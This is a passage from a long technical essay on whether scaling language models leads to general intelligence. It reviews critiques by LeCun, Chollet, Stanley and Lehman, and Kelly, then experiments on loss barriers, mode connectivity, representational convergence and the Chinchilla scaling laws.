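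Dreyfus had already met this reply in the 1960s. Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that nobody had ever demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus responded with a parody in which a fifteenth-century alchemist gives the same encouragement to people trying to turn lead into gold. The parody is fair, because not knowing of a barrier is weak evidence that there isn't one. (People did eventually make gold from lead, as Dreyfus noted, but only by working on the atomic nucleus.)

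Scaling trends have built up a longer track record since then. Carlini points to trends that have held across six orders of magnitude and wonders whether the burden of proof now lies with anyone who expects them to fail over the next three.

Carlini also asks sceptics to name in advance a limit that would change their minds if models passed it, and suggests four: language models can't learn from a few examples, can't surpass their training data, can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps, and can't produce new knowledge. By March 2025 Carlini considered the first three partly wrong. For example, models trained on the chess games of weak players had learned to play better than any of those players. Carlini thought producing new knowledge might be the last barrier, but AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures.

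Carlini still expects some fundamental limit, but has no idea what it is. A trend can also end without reaching a fundamental limit. NASA's funding grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, but its share of government spending then halved within five years. By 2025, nobody had walked on the moon for more than fifty years, although rockets could reach it.

### Text as the wrong thing to predict

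Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds an alternative to language models. The company raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), so LeCun has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument has two parts, one about data and one about the objective.

LeCun's argument about data rests on a calculation he repeated in November 2026, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which makes about 115 terabytes. So a four-year-old has taken in as much raw data through vision alone as the largest language models get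 from text. LeCun also holds that text contains only a narrow, abstract part of what people know about the physical world, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of useful information. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, while a textbook is much less repetitive. People born blind also develop general intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes, although they do have touch, hearing and the ability to act. The conclusion also applies only to training on text alone, and gives no reason why the same kind of model couldn't learn from video.

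For that, LeCun needs the part about the objective. As 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a report from a Taiwanese financial news site, presents it, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Intelligent action requires predicting what one's actions will do, and searching among possible plans for one that works.
2. A language model learns which text is likely to come next. When it writes a plan, it favours words that sound like a good plan, without simulating what would happen.
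3. Tools, document retrieval and similar additions supply abilities from outside, and don't change how the model learns about the world.
4. Getting better at predicting text therefore doesn't lead to human-like intelligence.

LeCun thinks predicting video in the same way would not solve this, because the real world is continuous and uncertain. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next image. If you push an open bottle of water, you know that it may fall, but not which way or how every reflection on the glass will change. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what happens next and leaves out such details. This weakens the optic nerve calculation, since much of the data included in it is detail that JEPA is supposed to ignore.

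The evidence for JEPA is still small in scale. LeWorldModel, a model with only 15 million parameters, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, which requires pushing a block into position. It planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods.

LeCun's main evidence against language models is what AI can't yet do. In October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that no robot could match a ten-year-old and that no car could drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) also reports that LeCun conceded that current systems do well at coding and mathematics, describing both as predictable sequences. This is a large exception when forecasting AI's effects on research or office work.

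Premise 2 is the most doubtful. To predict the next word in a story about a falling bottle, it helps to have some model of how bottles fall. Carlini was once fairly certain that predicting text would not produce an internal model of the world, but he later gave up that view. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, argues that language models already work as world models. He reasons that because they are sequence models, they can take in video frames as well as words, and in doing so learn about causes and how objects relate. ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 피지컬 AI 시대, LLM이 곧 '월드 모델'…노빅 "기존 토대 활용해야"* (2026) reports Norvig's advice to build physical AI on top of these models instead of starting again.

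LeCun and Norvig use similar examples to support opposite conclusions. LeCun notes that many language models recommend walking when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, failing to account for the need to bring the car. Norvig notes that older software suggested cycling to return a rental car, while today's models account for the driver being without transport after returning it. Neither example shows how such errors change with scale, which a forecaster needs to know.

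The training objective has also changed. Carlini explains that DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever led to right answers. Such a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, as well as from predicting the next word. It still doesn't have a child's experience, but an argument against pure text prediction now applies to only one stage of its training.

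LeCun rejects the present recipe for AI and its training objective but not optimisation, since his JEPA is also a deep network that learns by lowering a loss. He would keep language models to handle language, code and mathematics within a larger system. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun said in September 2026 that AI more intelligent than people would probably arrive eventually, but not within three years.

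This is compatible with Astral Codex Ten's reply that new paradigms tend to continue the old trend. The essay compares AI methods to a family tree and asks how far back the branch leading to general intelligence would have to start. LeCun's approach branches off at the transformer but keeps deep learning, so most of the accumulated knowledge would carry over. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, whereas a new design could use today's data centres almost at once.

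That may be too optimistic if the new design runs badly on chips built for transformers, as capsule networks did. A JEPA model also has a different loss from a language model, so the language model's scaling law can't predict its loss curve. The trend in what AI systems can do might still continue.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to the way the field measures progress:

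1. A system's skill at a task depends on the knowledge that its developers built in, on how much it has practised, and on how well it generalises.
2. Developers can therefore "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, without making the system generalise any better.
3. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.
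4. Greater skill therefore doesn't show greater intelligence, and anyone who wants general intelligence must optimise for generality directly.

Chollet illustrates premise 2 with a lookup table. A program stores situations from a video game along with the right move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it will play superbly, but its ability to generalise will be no greater than when the table was nearly empty.

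Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play. That is nearly 400 million hours, or about 40,000 times as much as a person who practices for 10,000 hours. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

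Roughly, Chollet's measure divides the difficulty of generalising to a task by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed, then averages the result over a chosen range of tasks. To estimate this, Chollet created ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to prepare for. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses interactive environments and counts the moves a system needs to solve one it has never seen. An AI system beats the test if it needs no more moves than people do, on average, across all the private environments.

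One reply disputes the definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may be so narrow that the test measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

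A more important reply for forecasting is that skill gained from training data may be enough. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. If laboratories can train systems to do most of the work that people do with computers, the economic effects will follow whether or not the systems count as intelligent. Chollet's objection still applies where nobody can foresee the task and collect data for it, as in much of robotics and at the edge of scientific knowledge.

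It is also unclear whether premise 2 applies to large models. Unlike a lookup table, a neural network might generalise better with more data if it learns general methods that it can reuse. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested that deep learning was close to a lookup table, but he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. Systems with more computing power have since beaten the first version of ARC, though *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

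If Chollet is right, forecasters have been extrapolating from the wrong measure, but they could use efficiency instead, which researchers can measure, plot and try to improve. His argument is therefore against the current objective rather than against optimisation itself.

### Goals that hide the route

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study artificial evolution, make an argument that does apply to optimisation itself. They developed it in *Abandoning Objectives*, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) summarises the main problem. Reaching an ambitious goal depends on intermediate discoveries, or stepping stones. Many of these look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what measures as close to the goal will discard them. Aiming directly at the goal can therefore prevent people from reaching it.

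Their best-known demonstration uses simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary program makes many slightly different robot controllers, keeps the best ones, varies them and repeats. If "best" means ending nearest to the exit, the robots crowd into a dead end close to the exit but walled off from it. Novelty search instead keeps robots that end up somewhere new, however far they are from the exit. In these mazes, it was significantly better at finding the way out than selecting for closeness to the exit.

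The earlier example of two crossing curves contains the same trap, since a laboratory that compared only small runs would have discarded the better recipe. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) suggests that such traps are normal in real problems, because as a problem grows in size and complexity, it becomes unlikely that any score leads straight to the solution.

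However, novelty search works well in a maze partly because there are only so many places to end up, and it is obvious when two of them differ. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems that limit the possible behaviours and offer an intuitive way to describe them. In a network with billions of weights, almost every change produces something new, and almost all of it is useless. Someone has to decide which differences count, as Lehman and Stanley had to in the maze. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that if we compare such decisions by the quality of what the search finds, we have brought objectives back.

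The 2012 study takes a middle course, in which novelty search proposes candidates and a person picks the promising ones. It also acknowledges that objectives are sometimes useful. A healthy research field works in much the same way, with many groups trying different things and others scaling up what looks good.

The history of language models partly supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that stepping stones don't resemble the goal. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and predicting the next word doesn't look much like a plan for building general intelligence. But the claim also counts against the view that intelligence is a different kind of problem, because if it is right, text prediction could fail to resemble intelligence and still lead to it. It does, however, weaken forecasts that depend on researchers finding new methods on schedule, especially while most of the field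 is working on one design.

### Many abilities and no single score

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, written before today's language models, Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He says intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and each animal has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly adds that in engineering no design can be the best in every respect, and concludes that no single AI system will do everything better than people.

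The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Combining success at countless goals in countless environments into one score requires deciding how to divide up the goals and environments and how much each one counts. Reasonable people could choose differently and get very different scores. An exponential curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis, so a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially has no definite meaning.

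Suppose a person scores 5 on each of three abilities, and an AI system scores 9, 2 and 5. With equal weights, the system averages 5.3 and ranks above the person. If the second ability counts double, it averages 4.5 and ranks below. Neither ranking is more correct. But a system that scores 6, 7 and 8 ranks above the person under any choice of weights, so AI can surpass people even if intelligence is not a single number.

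AI may not need to be better than humans at every ability to far surpass us overall. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though intelligence isn't a single quantity. Biological brains have limitations that AI doesn't share, so a similar gap could open between AI and us. The comparison shows that such gaps are possible, but not that scaling current methods will produce one.

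Kelly's premise about trade-offs is true for a fixed budget. A car designer who wants more speed may have to give up comfort, but a designer with ten times the money can have more of both. Scaling increases the budget. A company can also connect many specialised systems and sell them as one product, and a worker displaced by it would care little whether it counted as one mind.

Kelly also objects that only the resources going into AI are growing exponentially. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that intelligence is too, Kurzweil replied that exponential improvements in computing and algorithms add levels of ability one at a time. Forecasters who use scaling laws can accept this, because they already assume that each small reduction in loss takes several times more compute.

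Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove broad ability either. In people, these scores correlate with other abilities, but the correlation may not hold for machines. Researchers can measure whether it does. If many abilities rise together as models grow, a single number will be a useful summary of them, even if the correlation isn't a law of nature.

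### Results that would tell these accounts apart

The critics and the extrapolators expect different results in at least six cases.

1. **Limits named in advance.** If AI systems keep crossing lines that sceptics drew beforehand, the comparison with the tree-climber loses force. If a line holds through several tenfold increases in compute while the loss keeps falling as predicted, that would count against extrapolating from loss to general ability.

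2. **Robots that learn from practice.** LeCun's case would suffer if a model built on today's sequence predictors learned unfamiliar physical tasks about as quickly as a teenager learns to drive. The extrapolator's case would suffer if such models levelled off while JEPA models, trained with the same compute, kept improving.

3. **Moves needed in a new environment.** Chollet's lookup-table comparison implies that adding data to the same recipe makes a system more skilled but no better at learning. A steady fall in the number of moves that larger models need would contradict this, provided that developers hadn't trained them on similar puzzles. If skill kept rising and the number of moves stayed the same, extrapolators would have to limit their forecasts to tasks for which training data exist.

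4. **The origin of the next big advance.** Lehman and Stanley's argument suggests that it will come from work that scored badly on the measures of its day. A long run of major advances that had all looked better from their first small tests would count against them. An advance from a neglected line of research, with a jump that no existing curve predicted, would count against the extrapolator.

5. **Tasks at which people still win.** Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and AI systems have different architectures. They would be wrong about this if one system came to match or beat people at practically every task anyone thought to try. If the weak spots stayed just as weak while average scores rose, the averages would be a poor guide to general ability.

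6. **The length of a stall.** Astral Codex Ten expects any stall in scaling to last only a few months. A stall of many years, with money and computing power still available, would count heavily against that. LeCun has also set a date, predicting that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone. If laboratories are still getting large gains from language models after that, this prediction will have failed, even if LeCun turns out to be right about what comes later.

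## Experiments on where training ends up

Extrapolation requires repeated runs of one recipe to end at similar losses, but runs with similar losses may reach different solutions. Two models that perform equally well on average may still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data.

### Measuring a barrier between two networks

Suppose we train two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different seeds. Each is a long list of weights, so we can mix them. We might take 90% of every weight from A and 10% from B, then 80% and 20%, and so on, and measure the loss of each mixture. Plotting these losses shows the height of the ground along a straight line from A to B. The loss barrier, as *BUMP* (2026) defines it, is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two ends:

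barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

Here λ is B's share of the mixture, from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, the barrier between the two minima is 1, the height of the hump.

With one weight, there is no way around the hump, but a network with millions of weights has millions of directions in which a path could bend. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't prove that two networks lie in separate valleys. Researchers often say that two networks share a "basin" if the barrier between them is close to zero. They can measure that barrier, but a basin in this sense differs from a basin of attraction, which depends on where descent leads from every starting point.

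### Paths that bend

Loss is usually very high somewhere along the straight line between two trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks to sort small pictures into ten categories. For one architecture, the error rate near the middle of the line reached 90%, which is no better than guessing.

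They then looked for a path with one bend. They placed the bend halfway between the two trained networks, picked a random point on the path, measured the loss of the network at that point, and moved the bend slightly to reduce that loss. After repeating this many times, they had a path along which the training loss and the test error hardly changed.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) independently found such paths using a method from molecular physics. The researchers placed a chain of networks between two minima and adjusted each one to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. The training loss along the finished paths was essentially the same as at the minima, although the test error rose slightly.

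The networks at the two ends made different mistakes, so they were not just rearranged copies of each other. Draxler and colleagues found that at most 70% of the pictures one network got wrong also fooled the other. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of a network at one end with those of a network partway along the path. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the combination did as well as one made from the two ends, so the path led through networks that had learned different things.

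Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. This undermines the idea that training runs get trapped in valleys with high walls, at least for image networks of that size. But a level path only joins solutions that are about equally good, so solutions with much lower loss could still exist elsewhere.

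Sometimes we can rule out a much deeper valley elsewhere in the loss landscape. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned to add numbers modulo 97, so that 96 + 2 gives 1. In ten repeated experiments, the loss stayed below about 0.0015 along the whole path between two separately trained networks. Since the loss can't go below zero, no other valley could be more than about 0.0015 deeper. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for language models, so finding a level path between two of them doesn't rule out a much deeper valley.

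### Matching the hidden units

Part of the barrier on the straight line between two trained networks comes from the order of their hidden units, which doesn't affect what a network computes. Suppose the first unit in network A detects vertical edges and the second detects horizontal ones, while network B has them in the opposite order. The two networks do the same thing, but averaging their weights gives two units that each half-detect both kinds of edge. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the units were put in matching order, most solutions found by gradient descent would have no barrier between them.

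Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed practical ways to do this. Their fastest method compares only the weights:

1. Choose one layer of network B and keep the order of units in all the others fixed.
2. Score every possible pair of a unit in A and a unit in B by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which a standard algorithm does quickly, and reorder B's units to match.
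4. Move on to another layer, because the new order changes the scores in neighbouring layers. Stop when no layer changes any more.

This method isn't guaranteed to find the best matching, which is very hard to do for networks with several layers. But it took 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a standard image network. A second method pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. A third uses gradient descent to find an ordering of the units that lowers the loss of the network halfway between the two, and it gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

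On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier completely. On the ten-category pictures, the barrier disappeared only for networks much wider than the standard design. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set of pictures, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. In another test, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on differently skewed halves of a dataset. After matching, a mixture of the two had a lower test loss on the full range of data than either network, though it did worse than a network trained on all the data.

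Ainsworth and colleagues argued that the loss landscape often contains nearly a single basin once we allow for reordering. They also listed cases where their methods failed, including narrow networks, networks early in training, some learning rates, and the ConvNeXt image architecture.

A hand-built counterexample uses the task of recognising points in a square that are both left of centre and above it. One tiny network checks the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, while another makes the same checks in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but none of the four possible reorderings of their neurons removes the barrier between them, because the features are in different layers. Solutions in separate basins therefore exist, and if training rarely finds them, the reason is partly gradient descent and not just the landscape.

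The conjecture is also almost impossible to disprove for a network of realistic size. A large barrier may only mean that the search missed the right order, and there are too many orders to check them all. A successful search is therefore more informative than a failed one.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that even the successful experiments show only that we can match any two networks to each other, which is weaker than the claim that all solutions lie in a "single basin." If they did, we should be able to choose one ordering of each network's neurons and remove the barriers between all the networks at once. The study found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, and describes this as the first evidence that the stronger claim may sometimes hold.

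### Barriers between language models

Reordering hidden units is not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that there are other ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. For example, a transformer passes information from layer to layer as a long list of numbers. We can rotate the space those numbers describe if we also adjust the weights that each layer uses to read and write them.

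Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used gradient descent to find changes of this kind that lower the loss of the mixtures. They adjusted both networks instead of holding one fixed. The table gives the barriers they measured between separately trained Pythia models.

| Parameters | No matching | Matching by weights alone | Li and Shen's method |
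|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A rise of 6.28 in the loss means the typical probability for the correct token is about 530 times lower, so the unmatched mixture is useless. A rise of 0.18 means it is only about a sixth lower. Most of the apparent distance between these models therefore came from different ways of representing similar computations.

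The barrier at 160 million parameters, which Li and Shen call near zero, is larger than the reduction in loss of about 0.1 that the Chinchilla fit gives for a tenfold increase in compute from 10²³ operations. This comparison is rough because the models and texts are different. The barrier also does not shrink steadily with model size. It stayed low in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher in OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from a different family.

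Some of the remaining barrier may come from an imperfect search. Adjusting both networks instead of one lowered the barrier at 160 million parameters from 0.27 to 0.18, apparently because it made the search easier, since adjusting one could in principle achieve the same result. Other researchers have extended the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports low barriers between such models after matching their experts.

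Other experiments test weights close to those of a single model. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's weights can move some distance in most directions with almost no effect on its performance, but that moving them further rapidly destroys all its abilities. Pretraining creates a broad basin of such weights for basic language skills, and later training creates basins close to it for mathematics, coding and safe behaviour. These basins are clearer in larger models. They appear mainly on tests in which the model has to write an answer, while performance changes smoothly on tests that score the probabilities it gives to answers. How suddenly the abilities disappear therefore depends partly on how researchers measure performance. Testing the weights around one model also can't show what other basins exist.

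### Similar scores, different rules

The clearest evidence for separate basins in language models comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They studied copies of BERT, an early language model, further trained on a specific task. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. The random seed set only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

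One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't. A model can often get the right answer by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Ordinary test questions rarely expose this shortcut, so the researchers also used questions on which it fails.

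The barriers were low between models that relied on the shortcut, and between models that didn't, but high between the two groups. The researchers could sort the models into groups using only the loss on ordinary questions, and a model's group predicted how it would do on the special ones. They found similar groups in a paraphrase recognition task. Scrambled units are unlikely to explain these barriers, because every copy began from the same weights.

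More training did not bring the two groups together. Some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but those deep inside either group became more firmly settled there. This fits the single-basin objection, according to which continued descent improves a solution of the wrong kind. However, one group did better than the other on ordinary questions, so the ordinary loss carried some information about which rule a model had learned.

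A network may settle into a basin early. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), if researchers copy a network early in training and train the copies separately, a straight path of low loss can connect the results. Networks trained separately from the start usually need a curved path, or need their neurons matched first.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined how such splits change with scale. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't.

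As the models grew, the share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose that 30% of runs reach 80% accuracy and the rest score zero. The average is 24%, but a researcher who trains one model will most likely get zero. If 60% of runs succeed at a larger size, the average rises to 48%, but the most likely score jumps to 80%. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so a gradual change in the odds can look like a sudden jump in ability.

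Some size thresholds were real, however. No single-layer model learned to handle the longer numbers, whatever its width. With three layers, successful runs appeared abruptly as models grew, at a size well below the one where most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took two pretrained Qwen models, replaced the weights in the top layers with random ones, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds. The runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored about 25% or higher. The two clusters differed mostly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the required format, and all the runs shared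 most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment may not show how much full pretraining runs would differ.

The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate the loss from almost any of the runs, but predicting scores on the multiple-choice questions would also require knowing the odds of a run landing in each cluster.

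Scale doesn't always determine which solution training finds. In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but a minority scored zero.

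### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser can also influence which solution a training run finds. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. In a loss landscape with many minima, different optimisers can take different paths early in training and settle in different minima. Speed would be the only difference that mattered if the landscape were a simple bowl, because every good optimiser would then reach the same minimum.

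Their examples use small networks that learn several versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changes to different weights interact, forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The Shampoo networks also stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions, even when both sets of networks started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues present these examples as closer to thought experiments than to proof, and the examples don't show that the same happens in large language models.

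In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to that case by training language models with 30 to 50 million parameters. They compared AdamW with the newer optimiser Muon. AdamW produced weight matrices that amplify a few directions much more than the rest, while Muon spread the amplification more evenly. One measure of how many directions matter was 61 for a model trained with AdamW and 140 for one trained with Muon.

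Yet the two models had almost the same loss, 3.51 and 3.48. After matching the models, the researchers found a path with one bend between them, and the loss was no higher than 3.55 at any point they reported. This suggests that the optimisers had reached different parts of one connected region. The number of important directions increased steadily along the path. Some networks in the middle of such paths did better on unfamiliar text than the losses at the two ends would suggest.

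Zhang and colleagues also proved that two solutions aren't always connected by a low-loss path. They constructed a problem for a network with only two hidden units in which solutions suited to AdamW and Muon both have zero loss, but every path between them, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½. In a sufficiently wide network, the zero-loss solutions form one connected set. Like the results on matching, this suggests that extra width removes high-loss barriers between solutions, but it doesn't make the solutions behave alike.

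### Comparing models from different recipes

Most of these experiments keep the recipe fixed or change only the optimiser, which limits what they can contribute to the dispute about scaling. To measure a barrier, researchers have to average the weights of two networks, which makes sense only if the networks have the same or a very similar architecture. The barrier between a transformer and a design with different parts is therefore undefined. Even a proof that every transformer shares one basin would leave open whether another architecture could do better. Most of the networks are also tiny by current standards, and the largest that Li and Shen tested have about 7 billion parameters.

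Researchers can compare models from different training recipes by comparing their internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input. Two models' lists may differ in length, but we can still check whether they represent the same inputs as similar. For example, we could give a vision model a thousand pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, we find the ten others with the most similar representations in the vision model, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many of the ten match.

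Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. The researchers suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the choice of training recipe may matter less than the single-basin objection assumes, because different recipes would lead toward the same model of reality.

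Several groups have since questioned how researchers measure this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is the main critique, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises its findings. Larger models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and combine the results, and if they report only the best match, models with more layers have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, the critics shuffled the inputs to break the correspondence between them and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

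After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which inputs they represented as close neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours, which is a weaker kind of convergence.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match across layers can remove a trend in overall similarity, so they consider overall convergence still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that measures of similarity give inconsistent results and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

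*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a problem that matters more for forecasts of ability. It found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had similar representations while processing a question but did not reason about it in similar ways. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On a common measure of overall similarity, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture rather than learning. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on that measure. But the measure is also one of those whose trends largely vanished after the correction for chance, so the result is weaker evidence against the agreement about close neighbours.

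Even if models are firmly shown to converge, the reason might be that the world has one structure that any capable system must capture, or that developers train similar networks by gradient descent on overlapping data. Comparisons with brains could help separate these explanations, because brains have a very different design and learn from different experience. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* includes the human brain in the convergence it describes as well established. If that agreement remains after the same corrections for chance, it would be hard to attribute to similar networks and training.

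## Predicting the loss of large training runs from small ones

The fairest test of extrapolation is to record a prediction before a training run and compare it with the result. Developers can do this with loss by training a set of small models in pilot runs, fitting a curve to their losses, and using the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

The curves are also used for the more everyday task of dividing a compute budget between model size and data, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes as their main purpose. Early on, the curves predicted the loss correctly, but the advice on how to divide the budget was wrong.

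### A good trend with bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss of language models fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

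In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the team behind Chinchilla, concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, or roughly threefold each for ten times the compute. Their formula gives each its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND, and with fixed compute a model twice as large must be trained on half as many tokens. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.45 with the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

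DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using similar compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It implies that the best split of compute between parameters and tokens would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

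The loss kept falling smoothly while developers followed the wrong advice, because a model that is too large for its data still improves when both grow. A fourfold waste is expensive, but it has little effect on a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, including whether to count the weights that turn tokens into numbers, how long to warm up the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), and whether to retune such settings at each model size. These choices matter most in small models, which forecasters rely on.

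Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't cover developers who run out of fresh text but can still buy compute. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. For 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's rule recommends 250 billion parameters. Their formula, which adds terms for repeated text, overfitting and combining several models, recommends about 7,000 times as many at 10²⁹ operations. That budget is far beyond any run so far, whereas they report that their rule for training settings holds at 16 times the compute they fitted. The 7,000-fold difference is best read as a sign that advice on model size depends heavily on what is scarce.

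### The Delphi forecast

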